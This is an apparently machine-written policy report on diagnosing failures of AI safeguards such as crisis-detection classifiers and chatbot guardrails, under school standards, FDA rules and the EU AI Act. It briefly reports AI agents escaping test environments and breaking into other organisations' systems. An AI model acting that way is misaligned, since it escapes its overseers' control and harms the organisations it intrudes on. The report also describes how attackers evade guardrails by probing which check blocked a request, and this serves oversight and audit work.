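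The standards list signs of mental distress that a product should detect, including mentions of suicide, negative emotional language, phrases such as "no one will help" and sudden increases in use at night. The message about essay notes from the student using the history tutor contains none of the listed phrases or emotions. A supplier could build a detector for every sign on the list, which is not meant to be complete, and still miss that student. The fault would then be in the specification, and a school could find it by comparing the message with the supplier's crisis protocol, which the department expects suppliers to publish.

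If the protocol does cover indirect hints, the logs would show that the system failed, because they would contain the student's message and the tutor's reply but no alert. The department's logging requirements mention prompts, responses, performance metrics and alerts, but not a classifier's score for each message, its threshold, its version or the text it received. Without those details, the school can't tell whether the classifier missed the hint or a later step failed to send the alert.

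The standards require a product that blocks something to tell the student why, in language suited to their age, but they do not require the supplier to show that this explanation matches the actual cause of the block. They also require suppliers, more broadly, to make their decision-making processes understandable to users and government agencies. A supplier might try to meet this requirement with a general description, which would not help a school investigate one message.

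Protecting students' privacy also limits what teachers can see. Reports to teachers should show how emotionally a student engages with the product without disclosing what the student wrote, and suppliers should store only the data they need for monitoring and safeguarding. A teacher may therefore see a warning without the words that triggered it. To see those words, the safeguarding lead would need access to the full log, and the supplier would need to have kept it.

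Under national guidance for 2026, governing bodies should make sure someone reviews filtering and monitoring at least once a year and records the checks, according to the Tes checklist. *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards*, from Smoothwall, which sells filtering software, quotes a new paragraph saying that schools should consider whether they need a system that can handle AI-generated content in real time. If an update introduces a fault a week after a yearly check, the school could miss it until the next one.

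The department also plans to certify products. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the department opened a consultation on 10 November 2026, that it would run the scheme itself, and that participation may become a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. The value of a certificate will depend on how the department tests products. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, argues in evidence to Parliament that assurance should move from checking documents to independent audits of how systems behave. Even thorough testing before certification would not explain why a product failed on a particular student's message a year later.

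### Which failures a school can diagnose

A school can diagnose failures in its own procedures and find many of the inputs that cause a product to fail, but it needs the vendor's records to find out which part of the product failed.

| Failure | What the school can establish alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless essay triggers an alert | Whether certain words trigger it, by submitting edited copies | The classifier's score and the human reviewer's decision |
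| No alert for a student at risk | Whether similar messages also fail | Whether the software missed the message or a reviewer dismissed it |
| Nobody acts on an alert | Who received it and what they did | The delivery log, if it never arrived |
| A tutor gives unsafe advice after pushback | Which kinds of reply bring on the failure | The model version, system prompt and filters in use that day |
| Behaviour plans differ by race | Whether changing only the name changes the plans | Whether the model or the product's instructions cause it |

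A school can check whether monitoring software misses hazards by sending messages from a test account, ranging from indirect hints to explicit statements. It should first warn everyone who might respond, so that nobody calls the police about an invented student. If 6 of 20 test messages produce no alert and the product uses human reviewers, the school can't tell whether the software failed to flag those six or a reviewer dismissed them.

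A vendor could settle the question from its logs in a few minutes, but it has little reason to share them. Lurye reports that companies keep information such as false-alert rates private, and that the public can see it only where schools keep their own count. A school has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it could ask the vendor to keep each message's score, the threshold, the software version and any reviewer's decision for an agreed period, and to hand them over after an incident. It should also ask for a copy before it changes vendors, since a failure may be discovered only after the old contract has ended.

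## What regulators can demand and what they have obtained

A school usually has to bargain for a vendor's records, but some regulators can demand them by law. Rules on safeguards can require a developer to explain a decision, provide evidence of how well the safeguard performs, or let an authority examine it. The table applies each requirement to the message about the essay notes, which the history tutor's safeguard let through.

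| Requirement | What the developer would have to provide | Whether it needs a readable decision path |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The reason the safeguard passed this message | Yes, if the explanation has to match the actual cause |
| Evidence of performance | The share of indirect hints that the safeguard misses | No |
| Access for an authority | Scores, thresholds, policies and the model itself | No, but an authority can diagnose more with one |

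### The American test for clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions does not count as a device if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
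2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it is a device, so FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. This gives developers who want to avoid that review a commercial reason to meet Criterion 4.

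To meet it, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. It adds that clinicians understand a recommendation better when they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. But a summary of the method can be enough, and the same recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software, so FDA does not rule out opaque models in principle.

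One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. FDA would treat it as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not tell the clinician which key variables influenced the recommendation.

Suppose two tools read psychiatric outpatients' records and suggest follow-up options for a routine appointment next month. One is an additive model like the one for pneumonia, so a psychiatrist can see that two missed appointments and a lapsed prescription contributed most to a suggestion. This tool could meet Criterion 4 if the developer also discloses its inputs and validation. The other tool, a language model that gives a ranked list without reasons, would probably fail, as the mammogram software did.

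The second tool's developer could add a written rationale or a post-hoc list of important variables. FDA's recommendations for Criterion 4 do not include a test of whether those variables determined the output, so a tool could meet the recommendations with an unfaithful explanation.

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses a patient's information and sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, even if its reasoning is easy to read. Software that warns of an imminent suicide attempt would probably be a device too, whether it uses a keyword rule or an opaque classifier.

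According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2026 revision moved the limit on time-critical use from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but left FDA's overall approach unchanged. The law firm also notes that FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. A weekly list of patients whose messages suggest growing distress might or might not count as time-critical.

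Software that gives recommendations to patients fails Criterion 3 because its users are not health professionals. A readable safeguard therefore does not exempt a chatbot that advises patients from FDA's device rules under this test. FDA chooses not to enforce those rules for some low-risk software that gives patients recommendations.

Criterion 4 is based on the idea that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will use their own judgement. Experiments with people give only limited support for this. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps, for example, recovered only a small part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when a biased model advised them. FDA's advice to identify the guidelines and studies behind a recommendation has somewhat better support, from Chanda and colleagues' study of cited sources. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether they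 meet the criterion. Including deliberately wrong recommendations in such a test would show whether clinicians can use the explanation to catch errors.

### Evidence for mental health chatbots

Once software counts as a device, the FDA mostly looks at how it performs. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asked manufacturers to describe their model and data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how they will monitor the device after release. A manufacturer can provide all of this documentation for an opaque model.

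FDA's advisers discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. The chair excluded general chatbots from the discussion. FDA asked the advisers about a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

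The committee wanted trials to measure, among other things, how often such a device misses a safety event. This miss rate is one minus the device's sensitivity, and trials may record too few crises to estimate it well. If a trial recorded 15 genuine crises and the device caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With no misses, a trial would need 59 crises to show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5%.

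Someone also has to find the crises that the device missed. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot in which a classifier identified crisis risk and people also reviewed every message, so they could catch crises the classifier missed. A company that reviewed only flagged messages could not calculate its classifier's miss rate.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records more general advice on what users should know. The committee's suggestions include telling users that they are not talking to a human therapist, what the device is for, where to turn in a crisis, and how researchers demonstrated that it works. Several members also thought naming the underlying model could help. This information would not explain why a crisis message did or did not appear in a particular conversation.

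Two speakers from MIT, Dr. Celi and Mr. Hilel, asked the FDA to require test interfaces through which independent researchers and clinicians could simulate crises. An outsider could then use the interface, rather than a consumer account, to repeat a test like the one that made ChatGPT Health's banner disappear. Neither summary lists this proposal among the committee's recommendations.

Speakers also disagreed about who should test a device that keeps changing. Jacobson wanted developers to run the tests and FDA to audit their process. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said it was nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems, especially with FDA's limited resources. If FDA audits only the process, it will depend on the developer to include indirect hints in its tests.

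A product outside the device rules may never have to produce this evidence. Thomas Hull, who spoke about Slingshot AI's wellness app Ash, argued that such products can remain low-risk under existing guidance. Zuckerman answered that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection applies strongly to safeguards, since an app needs crisis detection when a user no longer fits its intended purpose.

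### Explanations under the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has three provisions on understanding high-risk systems. In education, high-risk systems include those that decide on admission, assess learning or monitor tests for cheating.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough that its deployer (the organisation using it) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, what information it can provide to help explain its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and override the system. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them in a way they consider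 harmful.

None of these provisions clearly requires a system to be interpretable by design. An explanation under Article 86 must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a college rejects an applicant partly because of an AI system's score. It could explain that the score counted for half and the applicant's grades for the rest. The applicant would understand the college's decision, but not why the score was low, and the college might not know either. If the vendor supplied a reason, Bordt and colleagues' objection to explanations from interested parties would apply.

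The list of high-risk uses in education does not include detecting distress, so the crisis safeguard alone would not make the history tutor high-risk, though grading students could. The Act also bans emotion recognition in schools, with limited exceptions, but the Commission's guidelines apply that ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces or voices, so a classifier that reads only text should be allowed.

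Schools and hospitals also have to wait for the high-risk duties to take effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for education and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the deferred duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also deferred.

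A system already on the market before these dates falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have their own rule. A private school that bought an opaque grading tool in November 2027 might therefore never receive the information that Article 13 requires. An update from the vendor could change that if it counts as a significant design change.

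One part of the Act already makes a product's legality depend on its safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material without significant modification and lack adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it.

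The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, list refusal training and output filtering among the measures that could count as adequate. Both can be completely opaque, so this rule concerns evidence of how well the safeguards perform. The safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse, and a readable decision path could make that easier.

### What the European Commission has asked for

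The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. The Commission usually begins with a request for information under Article 91, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

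Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model for an evaluation, through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This goes beyond the query access that Casper and colleagues considered insufficient for a rigorous audit. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely to be right because his firm represents model providers. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission would not name the recipients when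 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests that week.

It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies need not reply to a simple request about an AI system, but providers of general-purpose models risk a fine if they ignore a request. The companies did reply. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying in November that the AI Office was analysing the answers.

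Virkkunen also said that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about cases in which the companies' agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. One case was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The companies must report serious incidents and had done so, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give her an overall view. She had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

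A legal right to information does not help much when the company lacks the information. For example, if the developer of a crisis safeguard does not store the classifier's score for each message, no authority can obtain those scores later.

The Commission's authority over these incidents is disputed. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relies on a Euronews report, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale. Some experts therefore think the Act does not apply. A Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the European market. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

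None of these accounts reports that the European Commission has evaluated a model under Article 92 or obtained access to one. It still seems to be preparing to do so. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on another workshop, about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Independence matters for diagnosis because a developer that selects and pays its own evaluators can also limit what they inspect.

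If a product missed a crisis, the responsible authority would depend on who built it. According to Mondaq, the AI Office oversees systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. For those systems, its inspectors can interview people and visit the company's premises. If another company built the history tutor on OpenAI's model, a national authority would normally be responsible. That company could complain to the AI Office if OpenAI had not given it the technical information the Act requires.

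Even with these powers, an authority would need to identify a legal duty that the failure might have breached. Help Net Security lists large-scale risks for the most advanced models, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Encouragement of self-harm by a chatbot might count as manipulation. But a classifier's failure to flag a student's remark about essay notes fits none of these risks well, so the AI Office might have little reason to ask for the classifier's threshold.

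### Whether to tell users which safeguard stopped an answer

Operators also have to decide how much to reveal when the law doesn't specify it. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for questions about British public services, recorded such a decision in *Output guardrails* (2024). Testers trying to provoke bad answers had exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions to the model could fix, so it added a check on each answer before the user received it.

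The team considered running a separate language model call for each guardrail, which it saw as transparent and flexible, but this would be slower and more expensive. A single call combining all the guardrails would be faster and cheaper but less transparent, and the complex prompt might fail. A specially trained model would need many examples and further training. The team chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, after tests showed good accuracy.

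If each guardrail had run in a separate call, an auditor could have seen which one had stopped an answer, and a developer could have corrected that guardrail's prompt without changing the others. The individual verdicts would still have been unexplained, because each would have come from an opaque model.

The team also considered whether to tell users which guardrail an answer had failed or only that it had failed one. It chose the general message "in the first instance" to meet the deadline for a live pilot, and expected to improve the messages later. The record includes no security reason for this choice. The team noted that false positives would restrict how people could use the service. It accepted the risk of missed problems because the pilot was closed to the general public.

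A specific message helps most when false alarms are common. If a guardrail blocks the answer to an ordinary question about benefits, a user who sees a specific message could reword the question or report the mistake. With only a general message, neither the user nor the support staff would know what to change, unless the system also logged which guardrail had responded. An operator can keep that log regardless of what it shows users.

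The argument against disclosure is that it helps people evade the safeguard. Suppose a system has eight guardrails and one of them blocks an attacker's request. If the refusal message names that guardrail, the attacker knows what to disguise. Without the name, an attacker who tried each possibility in turn would need 4.5 attempts on average. This delay is useful mainly if the operator limits attempts or blocks accounts after repeated failures. Without such limits, the attacker can find the cause by deleting words and trying again, as an auditor would.

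More detailed disclosure carries more risk. A published list of phrases shows attackers exactly which words to avoid. An attacker who knew that *SafetyAnalyst* gives unlikely harms almost no weight could learn to make a dangerous request look unlikely to cause harm. But if the developer kept the weights secret, attackers might still discover the weakness through trial and error, and fewer people would be able to fix it.

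Crisis safeguards differ because the person who evades one may be the person it is meant to protect. A student who learns that "kill myself" alerts the school might stop using the phrase without being any safer. This is a good reason not to show students the exact trigger, although they should know that staff may receive alerts. Where a product must give students a reason for a block, as under the English standards for schools, "this topic may be harmful" could be enough and would not reveal the phrase list.

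The same concern is a much weaker reason to withhold details from an auditor or regulator, who can receive the phrases, scores and thresholds in confidence. Confidential records can still leak, so an authority may want to inspect the most sensitive ones at the developer's office instead of keeping copies.
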